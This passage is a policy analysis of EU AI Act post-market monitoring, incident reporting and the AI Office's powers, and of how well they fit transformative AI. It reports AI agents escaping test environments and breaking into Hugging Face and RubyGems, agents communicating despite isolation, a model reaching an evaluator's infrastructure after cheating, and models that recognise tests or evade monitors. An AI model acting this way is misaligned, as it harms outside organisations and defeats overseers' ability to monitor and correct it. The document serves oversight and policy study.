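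The European Commission (2025) left these reports out of its draft guidance on Article 73 and published a separate form on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The form follows the Code. The initial report covers the dates, the harm and victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence, the provider's response and its advice to the authorities. A root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, including near misses, can follow later. The law firm act legal points out in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the form has no field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. This small fault will make a long series of reports harder to follow.

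The Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Because evidence may disappear before anyone notices an incident, it also requires providers to have a process for recording relevant information beforehand.

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident by four kinds of harm, and a cybersecurity breach is not one of them. The Code's glossary says that the Act's definitions prevail over other interpretations. A signatory could therefore argue that a breach that injured nobody, damaged nothing and infringed no rights was not a serious incident. But that would make the Code's five-day deadline for reporting breaches almost pointless, so the more natural reading is that signatories have agreed to report them. A provider that has not signed the Code has a stronger argument that it need not do so.

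### A comparison with Article 72

| | High-risk systems, Article 72 | Models with systemic risk, Measure 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider watches | One system, judged against its intended purpose | A model in all its versions and uses |
| Yardstick | The Act's requirements on accuracy, oversight and so on | The provider's own risk tiers |
| Source of data | Mainly deployers, who "may" supply it | The provider's own services, public sources, users and outside evaluators |
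| Who sees the results | The provider, and an authority that asks | The AI Office, through Model Reports; the public may get a summary |
| Legal force | Binding, with practical effect from December 2027 | Voluntary Code under a binding Article 55 |

The Code is better designed than the monitoring rules for recruitment tools in two respects. Companies send their results to the authority without being asked, as manufacturers do under medical device law, and some of the data come from people outside the company.

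The Code sets a weaker standard. A provider of CV-screening software must at least meet the Act's requirements, while a model provider chooses the tests and the level of risk it will accept. The Code also covers large-scale dangers better than persistent discrimination. If a model slightly lowered women's scores in a thousand recruitment tools, its provider might find the problem while looking for risks to fundamental rights, but the problem falls under none of the four risks the Code specifies.

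Article 55 attaches a "presumption of conformity" to harmonised standards, not to the Code, although CSET describes one for the Code's signatories. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing still has considerable practical value, because the Commission has accepted the Code as adequate and promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to it.

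### The AI Office's powers over models

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission exercises this power through the AI Office and has been able to do so since 2 August 2026. The AI Office's powers over AI *systems* have a separate legal basis.

A case can begin with monitoring, a complaint or an alert. Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor compliance, including adherence to the Code, and lets companies that build on a model complain about its provider. Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk in the EU or meets the conditions for systemic-risk status. The panel must give the facts and its reasons. After informing the AI Board, the AI Office can act on the alert but does not have to.

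The panel could provide independent warnings, but it needs evidence to do so. Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and other information from a provider, and the panel can ask the Commission to do this on its behalf. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. The Office can demand access through the provider's interface or other technical means, including source code.

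Article 93 contains the strongest measures. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce it. The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before requesting measures, it may hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make the provider's commitments binding. Article 94 gives providers procedural rights, including an opportunity to respond.

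A provider that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to misleading answers and to breaches of Article 55.

Withdrawal works only for a model that the provider can switch off. Once people have downloaded a model, the provider can stop offering it but cannot delete their copies. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin says that even with a hosted model, a provider can announce that it has shut the model down and moved to another. He suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until its provider solves the safety problem.

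### Who has signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted the first signatories in August 2025. The Commission's undated list has 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Many signatories are small firms that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how widely that chapter applies.

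Meta declined to sign the code of practice. The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed it as of January 2026, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. Article 55 still binds these companies if they supply models with systemic risk in the EU. They must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means, and outsiders have no agreed text for judging those means.

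### The first requests and incident reports

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office requested information from more than 30 providers on two tracks, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Soares reports that the questions covered protection against security threats, independent testing and post-market monitoring. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser.

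Its first large test came when AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their testing environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post". Anthropic and Google later disclosed similar incidents, each involving three outside organisations.

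Lawyers disagree about whether providers had to report these events. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable. Hennis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI filed a report, apparently on that incident, but doubts that the law required it.

OpenAI did not file a formal report on an incident in May, when its models left their testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software components. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Soares treats a report as required by the Act. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require one.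 A signatory's deadline also runs from the day it discovers its model's involvement, so the date of the incident is not enough to determine whether OpenAI was late.

In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. These subjects match those of the August letters, so she may have been describing the same requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the questioning an investigation, though a request for information is an early step that does not imply a finding.

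Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned in September that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have publicly fined a model provider or ordered a withdrawal. It told Soares that providers' duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired, but legal scholars dispute what powers the Commission has before release. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

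### Changes that outsiders cannot see

Monitoring results are hard to interpret if nobody outside the company knows which version of a model produced them. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied changes that materially affect a deployed system's behaviour but that the provider does not publicly disclose. A provider can make such a change by retraining the model or by altering a safety filter, the standing instructions or the rules that send a question to one model or another, and users may see the same product name throughout.

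The study scored nine providers on 29 questions about version names, change logs, retirement, safety evaluations and outside monitoring. One researcher collected more than 270 pieces of evidence from public documents and ordinary access to the models, using archived web pages to reconstruct earlier versions of the documents. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. The researchers searched for counterexamples whenever all providers scored zero on a question.

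| Provider | Points | Share of applicable maximum |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62.2% |
| Cohere | 22 | 62.9% |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54.1% |
| Google | 18 | 48.6% |
| xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek | 15 each | 40.5% |
| AI21 | 12 | 34.3% |
| Meta | 8 | 21.6% |

The average was 16.4 points out of 37. Cohere has the highest percentage because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. Seven of the nine providers published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the same model that was in the safety evaluation. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version that customers could also use. None of the seven providers with a chatbot disclosed which dated version it was running.

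OpenAI's 40-page safety document for GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but does not connect those names to the dated versions customers could select, such as the one from 7 August 2025. DeepSeek used one model name for 19 months, while its public notes recorded ten releases under that name.

Abraham and Bucknall also used four questions to score seven companies that host other developers' models. Six received three points and Fireworks AI received two. One host, Replicate, identifies each version of a model by a code calculated from its contents, so the code changes if the contents do. Better identification is therefore feasible, although customers must still trust the host to run the version it names.

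The study measures public disclosure, not how often silent updates happen. A provider with a low score may have told the AI Office everything in a confidential Model Report. The scores also depend on one person's judgement and count quite different practices as if they were interchangeable. The finding that none of the nine providers had any public verification is stronger evidence than the ranking.

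This absence matters for the Code because independent evaluators are supposed to check what providers report. If an evaluator measures a 34% success rate in March and 44% in June, it cannot tell from public information whether the model improved, the safeguards weakened or the software around the model changed. Abraham and Bucknall propose that a large change in capability should trigger a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour should trigger updated documentation, and a changed component should trigger disclosure within a fixed period. Providers could still tune their models to the tests, so some tests would have to stay secret.

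Contract terms are another obstacle. Six of the nine providers have terms that restrict or could plausibly restrict benchmarking, and all six have signed at least the Code's safety chapter. The Code protects the evaluators they select from retaliation, but other researchers may lose access. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith tests in the public interest.

A model's retirement date can also be unclear. Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3 Haiku directly on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's hosting service listed it until 10 September. If the same happened to a model with systemic risk, the developer should keep monitoring until the later date, since the Code's monitoring period lasts as long as the model is available on the market.

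### Too weak or too burdensome

CSET's most serious criticism is that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. A company with a lenient limit can follow its procedure and still release a model that a more cautious competitor would hold back. The Code limits this freedom by requiring measurable tiers in advance and a justification that the AI Office can read, which makes it harder to move a limit just before a profitable release. CSET considers the chapter much stricter than companies' existing practice, though that is a low standard if, as CSET reports, nearly all of them had not defined acceptable risk.

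Unsettled science is a reason to leave providers some freedom. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on many questions and notes that most existing AI risk standards predate the most advanced models. (Ziosi was also a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code.) A fixed legal threshold could be obsolete within a year. But uncertainty about the right limit does not justify letting the company that profits from a release set it alone. The AI Office could at least compare the tiers that different providers submit and challenge the most lenient.

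CSET also regrets that the public will learn so little. Signatories need to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and not at all for similarly safe models. Some secrecy is reasonable because full reports could help attackers or reveal trade secrets, but it leaves most of the checking to the AI Office's small unit responsible for the most advanced models.

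Meta made the opposite complaint. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He was partly right about the text, because Article 55 does not mention free access for evaluators, six-monthly reports or a five-day deadline for cyber breaches. Virkkunen defended the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

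The Code is voluntary, which is a better defence than consultation but not a complete one. CSET expects the Code to indicate how rigorous the EU will want companies to be if they choose another route, so refusing to sign may save little work. The Code does reduce the burden for smaller firms, which can submit less detailed reports, and for models similar to ones already assessed. Regular tests and reports are probably a modest expense for a company that can afford to train a model above the threshold. Delaying a release could cost far more, but the Code requires a delay only when the provider itself judges the risk unacceptable.

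## Where the scheme fits transformative AI and where it fails

The EU's legislators designed Articles 72 and 73 for products like the CV-screening tool. Such a tool has one stated job, a supplier and paying customers. When it goes wrong, the harms are few enough to count and explain, and the supplier can replace the faulty version. Transformative AI may have none of these features. Some of the scheme's assumptions would then need only repair, but if others failed, an authority would have nothing to monitor.

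### A stated purpose

Providers monitoring a system under Article 72 judge it against its intended purpose. The provider of a general research agent could state that purpose as "carrying out the tasks a user sets", and almost everything the agent did would fit it. Ziosi and colleagues argue that risk managers have to look beyond intended uses, because the most advanced models' capabilities depend on their instructions, connected tools and surrounding systems. Methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

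*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and once proposed to deliver goods in person. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The system had the same purpose in both offices, so its purpose predicted very little about its behaviour.

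The Act's categories are also hard to apply to agents. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. An agent that trains employees on the job, for instance, may or may not fall under vocational training in Annex III.

A general system can still have narrow limits. The provider of an AI agent could list the accounts the agent may open, the sums it may spend and the systems it may change. Breaches would then be easy to recognise and count. The list would not cover harm done with permitted tools, such as giving useful advice to a fraudster. But permissions are a better standard for judging an agent than its intended purpose, and legislators could add them and keep the rest of the scheme.

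### Supply to the market

Most of the Act's duties begin when a company supplies its AI to others, so they may never apply to a company that builds a powerful model and uses it only to speed up its own research.

The Act treats such internal use unevenly. For AI systems, the duties also begin when a provider puts a system into service for its own use in the EU, so they apply to a bank that builds its own hiring tool. But the system must still be high-risk, and designing better AI is not a listed use. For general-purpose models, recital 97 exempts a model that its provider uses purely for internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Article 2(6) also exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely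 for scientific research and development. A developer could argue that a model used only for AI research qualifies.

The Commission takes the disputed view that a provider's duties begin with pre-training. This view is strongest for models that the provider intends to release to European customers and weakest for those that an American company keeps for internal use, because the Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market, and a recital cannot extend it to other companies.

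This gap already matters. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources in reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. Unreleased models also carried out the break-in at Hugging Face.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which describes its models as of July, covers an internal "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, the strongest model the company then supplied to anyone else. Anthropic claims that misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is less likely to lead to catastrophic harm through external use than through internal use, which EU law covers least clearly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise describes risks as now emerging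 earlier, during development, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

The assumption in the scheme that most needs replacing is the market trigger, because the duties to plan, keep logs and report incidents all depend on it. The trigger has good reasons behind it. Research involves thousands of experiments, most models harm nobody before release, and a university should not have to write a monitoring plan for each experiment. A company that holds back a doubtful model is also doing what regulators want. But a threshold based on capability could also exempt the university, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened without any customer using the models. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Under a market trigger, a company can also avoid the duties that come with release by keeping its strongest model to itself.

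### A fixed yardstick

The requirements for a CV-screening tool are vague, but its provider can at least calculate shortlisting rates and compare them over time. Nobody has an equivalent measure for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model behave better or only taught it to do well on the tests. Cotra also thinks talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute.

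Under the Code of Practice, each provider sets its own risk tiers, and it can be hard to tell whether a model has reached one. Anthropic, for example, has an early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, examined whether Anthropic's models had reached it by 15 July 2026. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR could not settle the question even with extensive internal data. Anthropic had also revised this threshold, and another for biological and chemical weapons, since its previous risk report. The revisions may have been improvements, but each one makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's.

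Drug regulators weigh benefits against risks case by case instead of applying a single fixed limit, and a provider of powerful AI could likewise argue its case to an authority. This approach is reasonable, but it relies more on the authority's judgment, so the authority must be independent of the provider and skilled enough to disagree with it.

### Harm small enough to learn from

Under product-safety law, regulators and manufacturers learn from accidents. If a lift door injures someone, inspectors find the fault and manufacturers change the design, which makes later passengers safer. This approach is acceptable only when each accident does little harm, which rules out learning from a catastrophe that kills thousands of people or that nobody can reverse.

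One might hope that a long record of safe use would make up for the lack of accidents to study. It helps less than it seems to. Suppose every use of a system has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, and the uses are independent. The probability of seeing no catastrophe in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

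(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*.

| Uses without a catastrophe | Upper bound on the rate | Catastrophes to expect in a billion further uses, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 per thousand | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 per million | 3,000 |
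| 1 billion | 3 per billion | 3 |

A million clean uses therefore still allow a rate of three per million. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the record alone cannot establish that. A provider would need three billion clean uses to show that the rate is below one in a billion.

Even these bounds are optimistic. Copies of one model share the same weights, so a situation that causes one copy to fail may cause all of them to fail. If a million uses come from only a thousand distinct situations, the relevant *n* is closer to a thousand, and the bound rises to three per thousand. An update can also change the failure rate and make the old record irrelevant. New opportunities to cause harm can do the same. For example, the record of an agent that has only handled invoices doesn't show whether it would damage a power grid if it had access to one.

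Engineers have a theory that lets them estimate a bridge's strength without waiting for bridges to collapse. A good theory of how a model works could likewise justify a much lower estimate than the 3/*n* that an AI developer gets from a clean record, but Cotra finds no such theory for loss of control.

### Precursors and near misses

A better approach is to count precursors, which are events that come before catastrophes and happen more often. The rate of catastrophe is the rate of precursors multiplied by the probability that a precursor leads to catastrophe, and the company can estimate the two factors separately.

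Suppose that in a million tasks an agent tries 40 times to use an account without permission, and a safeguard blocks every attempt. The company then plants 300 similar attempts, and the safeguard blocks those too. By the 3/*n* rule, the safeguard probably misses at most 1% of such attempts. The rate of successful breaches is therefore at most about 0.4 per million tasks (40 × 1%), or roughly 0.5 after allowing for chance in the count of 40. This bound is about one-sixth of the three per million that we would get from the absence of breaches in the million tasks alone.

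The calculation holds only if every catastrophe of this kind involves such an attempt and the planted attempts resemble the real ones. A very capable system might do something that nobody thought to plant.

The example also suggests that a useful precursor must happen often enough to be counted and must be a step towards the harm, so that more precursors mean more danger. It should leave time to act. Its definition must stay the same across versions of the system, and there must be a record of how many tasks the system carried out. Someone other than the system must record the precursor.

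Developers should also avoid training a model directly against the alarm that counts the precursor. If the count fell from 40 to 2 after such training, the model might have stopped making such attempts, or it might be making them without setting off the alarm.

| Possible precursor | What a rise could mean | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to exceed permissions | More chances of a serious breach | The count includes only attempts that somebody notices |
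| Harm that a safeguard narrowly prevented | Safeguards are under greater strain | A better monitor also raises the count |
| Reasoning that mentions a possible test | Test results deserve less trust | It reveals little about behaviour in real use |
| Users' complaints | Ordinary faults are more common | The link to catastrophe is weak |

A case from AISI's own testing illustrates the second row. One of its cyber tests was accidentally impossible to solve, and the model kept trying to cheat. AISI reports that the model eventually tried to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure from the open internet and set off a security alert. The attempt caused no damage and leaked no information. The event would not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, though it reveals more about the model than thousands of uneventful tasks would. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds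 because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

The second Singapore Consensus on research priorities for AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes behaviour that undermines human control as an early warning of scenarios in which people lose control. Such behaviour has already become a major practical obstacle to safety testing. Aviation law requires routine reporting of near misses, and Article 73 would need to do the same before it could serve as a model for transformative AI.

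### Faults that a provider can correct or recall

Recall works only while the maker can reach the product, so it fails for downloaded models. Bengio and colleagues report estimates that models with downloadable weights are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. If that gap persists, an authority that recalls a dangerous hosted model may gain about a year at most before similar abilities are available in downloadable models, which nobody can recall.

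Stopping an AI agent does not undo what it has already done. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that reversing an agent's actions requires a known safe state to return to, and for some actions, such as publishing a secret, no such state exists. Perez adds that several parties may control parts of an agent system, so stopping one part can leave others running. A capable system may also resist or get around attempts to stop it.

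A power to recall AI is worth little unless a particular person has the task of using it, because people may fail to use even a simple stop button. Perez gives the example of a man who became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. People walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and the man later died.

If hospitals and electricity companies came to depend on one model, a sudden recall might injure more people than the fault that prompted it. Authorities would be reluctant to order one, and the company would know this. The power to recall a model remains valuable, but it works best before society depends on the system. After that, it works only if those organisations have another way to do the job.

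### Reports that arrive in days

The Act gives providers between two and fifteen days to report an incident. According to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, so even a two-day deadline that began when OpenAI learned of their role would have started after the attack was over.

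At one action per second, 700 agents would take about 120 million actions in two days.

Incident reports serve mainly to warn others and find the cause, rather than to stop the incident in progress. Pilots, for example, also report near misses after landing. A report within a few days is often soon enough, but it is too late when other customers are running the same model, because they are exposed to the same fault without warning. A provider of powerful AI therefore needs automatic safeguards that act within seconds, followed by reports.

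AISI drew a similar lesson from its own mistake. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests and introduced tighter controls on internet access and real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work.

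### A provider able and willing to report on itself

Article 72 relies on the provider to look for its own faults. Anthropic's risk reports are a good test of this approach, because the company writes them without being required to by EU law and lets outsiders criticise them.

In the February 2026 edition of its Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR assessed this argument in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

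Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the report's August edition for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

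If a model is safe mainly because it is not yet capable enough to be dangerous, a finding that its risk is low will stop holding as the model improves. An authority that saw only the finding would not learn that it depended on the model's limited capabilities.

The terms of the review also matter. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that since October, six METR staff have had almost the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto their published risk analysis. For METR's November review, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

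*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff and all of its authority over Anthropic depends on Anthropic's consent. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Financial auditors could not work under those conditions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks cannot remove their supervisors.

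Gyges is right about the authority of METR's reviewers but underrates their usefulness. Although they were far from ideal inspectors, they found weaknesses that readers of the public report could not have seen. Their work supports giving outsiders a legal right to the underlying evidence.

Companies' ability to judge their own models may be a bigger problem than their willingness to do so honestly. Mills found employees who fear that executives will put profits before safety, but even an honest company may be unable to assess its models. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI, including in safety tests, so their staff may struggle to check the supervision. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of its misalignment assessment.

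Despite these faults, the provider will remain the main source of information for years, because nobody else could take over its job. Gardhouse and colleagues report that METR has about 30 staff and concentrates on a fairly narrow set of risks. They put base pay for senior technical posts at the EU's AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000. Technical posts at METR pay $200,000 to $340,000, and those at the leading AI companies pay more.

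### What an authority can see of an agent

Gardhouse and colleagues object that much of the information providers must send to authorities dates from before the system reaches the market. A report can be accurate when sent and still miss the most important risks, because these appear when an agent gets new tools or is used in a new setting. Periodic updates may miss them too.

Information about an agent is also split among companies. Suppose an AI agent that books travel pays for the same flight 900 times. One company developed the model, another built the agent, a third uses it and a fourth runs the payment tool, and each has part of the record. The tool's supplier is usually neither a model provider nor a system provider, so the Act affects it mainly through its contracts with other companies. Gardhouse and colleagues expect authorities to have trouble establishing which component caused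 an incident. They also find no specific duty on system providers to report the results of their own investigations.

Authorities have strong powers to investigate, but something has to prompt an inspector to open a particular file. Gardhouse and colleagues would therefore rely less on one-off reports and more on ongoing observation of how agents behave in practice.

A live feed of everything every agent does would expose people's private messages and companies' secrets to the state. Most of the time, an authority would need only regular totals, such as the number of tasks, blocked actions and attempts to exceed permissions. It could ask for individual records when the totals changed.

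### A system that behaves the same when watched

The Belgian inspector in the earlier example could trust the paired-CV test because the tool scores invented applications the same way it scores real ones. If a system can recognise a test and act differently in it, the results do not show how it behaves in real use.

Recent models very often recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't mean that the model behaved differently as a result, but according to Gao, AISI also found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

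AISI also measured how well monitors work. In a simulated environment with weak protection, Mythos 5.2 got past its limits without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI had turned off the model's safeguards. The model refused to take part in 64% of runs, so it succeeded undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor, which had access to the model's actions but not its reasoning, caught nearly all of the most complex attempts.

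The other main way to supervise a model is to read its reasoning, but this is becoming less informative because models can work out more without writing it down. Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on interviews with 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could weaken. It concluded that existing methods still largely worked, but that some losses might go unnoticed because nobody routinely tracks the properties on which the methods depend. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of these properties were weakening, some of them faster than experts at AISI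 had expected. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, points out that people can only contain what they can see.

Product law has dealt with test recognition before. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while the test lasted, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI systems can also be checked in real use, which is the hardest setting to imitate, and this makes monitoring after supply more important. The remedy is only partial, because Volkswagen's software looked for one standard test, while a capable model might also behave differently when it expects someone to read the logs. AISI considers monitoring still useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

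This also weakens the statistical evidence from safe use. If a system behaves well whenever it detects a monitor, a million monitored uses without a failure limit the failure rate to three per million only for monitored uses.

### What carries over

Several parts of the scheme do not depend on the assumptions that fail. One is the duty to monitor a system for as long as anyone uses it. This duty would have to begin earlier for transformative AI, but otherwise it suits transformative AI even better than recruitment software, because a transformative system's tools, users and abilities will change more after supply.

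Logs and preserved evidence have already proved useful. Perez notes that outside investigators of the break-in at Hugging Face established that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They could do so only because a record survived. An investigator of a more capable system will need the exact version of the model and records of its permissions and actions, all stored where neither the system nor a nervous employee can alter them.

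A named responsible party matters for the same reason. Hugging Face could defend itself but could not tell whom to call. If every agent carried an identifier that led to a company with a legal duty to answer, a search that took four days might take minutes. The power to order a recall also carries over, at least for models on a company's own servers, and authorities should keep this power even though it does not work for models that people have downloaded.

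Like a ship's register or an aircraft's flight recorder, these parts help after almost any kind of failure, including failures that nobody considered when writing the rules.

### Whether product safety is the right frame

Gardhouse and colleagues object to the Act's whole approach, which they call artefact-centric. The Act attaches duties to a model or system and assumes that the risk lies within it. But an agent's danger depends at least as much on the accounts it can use and the other agents it interacts with. They would regulate those surroundings as well, partly through contract law, liability and financial regulation. They also point to new laws in California and New York that attach duties to large developers instead of particular products, though these laws may not cover a dangerous agent from a small firm.

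The criticism is convincing for agents, but it is a stronger reason to supplement product law than to drop it. An authority can start an investigation from an object with a name, a version and an owner. Without one, a court would have to work out who was responsible for a loose collection of software before it could ask what went wrong.

A different view is that societies should put more effort into withstanding failures. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added societal resilience as a fourth main area of research, alongside risk assessment, development and control, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Their proposals include screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing weaknesses in critical software faster. Faster repair is needed because new models have raised the number of vulnerabilities that people find in some critical software by more than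 1,000%.

Resilience has a great advantage over monitoring by providers because it does not depend on their honesty or on anyone's ability to recall a model. A laboratory that screens DNA orders can stop a dangerous one whether the customer used a hosted model, a downloaded model or a textbook. But some harms leave little to recover, and Bengio and colleagues also note that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. The two approaches work best together. The laboratory can screen orders without any report from an AI company, but it will screen them better if someone monitoring the models warns it what customers have begun to ask for.

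## Legal routes for extending the duties

The European Commission can bring more AI under the monitoring duties without a new law by adopting delegated acts, which are binding rules that take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. For example, it can change the list of high-risk uses in Annex III and the threshold for models with systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). However, delegated acts may change only the non-essential elements of a law, so the Commission could not use one to cover models that nobody supplies in the EU.

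### Adding uses to Annex III

Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III if the system is intended for one of the eight areas already listed and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already there. Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend this period by three months. Once a use is added, the whole high-risk regime applies to it, including Articles 72 and 73.

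For example, the Commission thinks software that decides which debtors a collection agency pursues might fall under essential services or the justice system, so it could add such software. It could not add an AI agent that designs other AI models, because AI research falls outside the eight areas and only new legislation can create a ninth.

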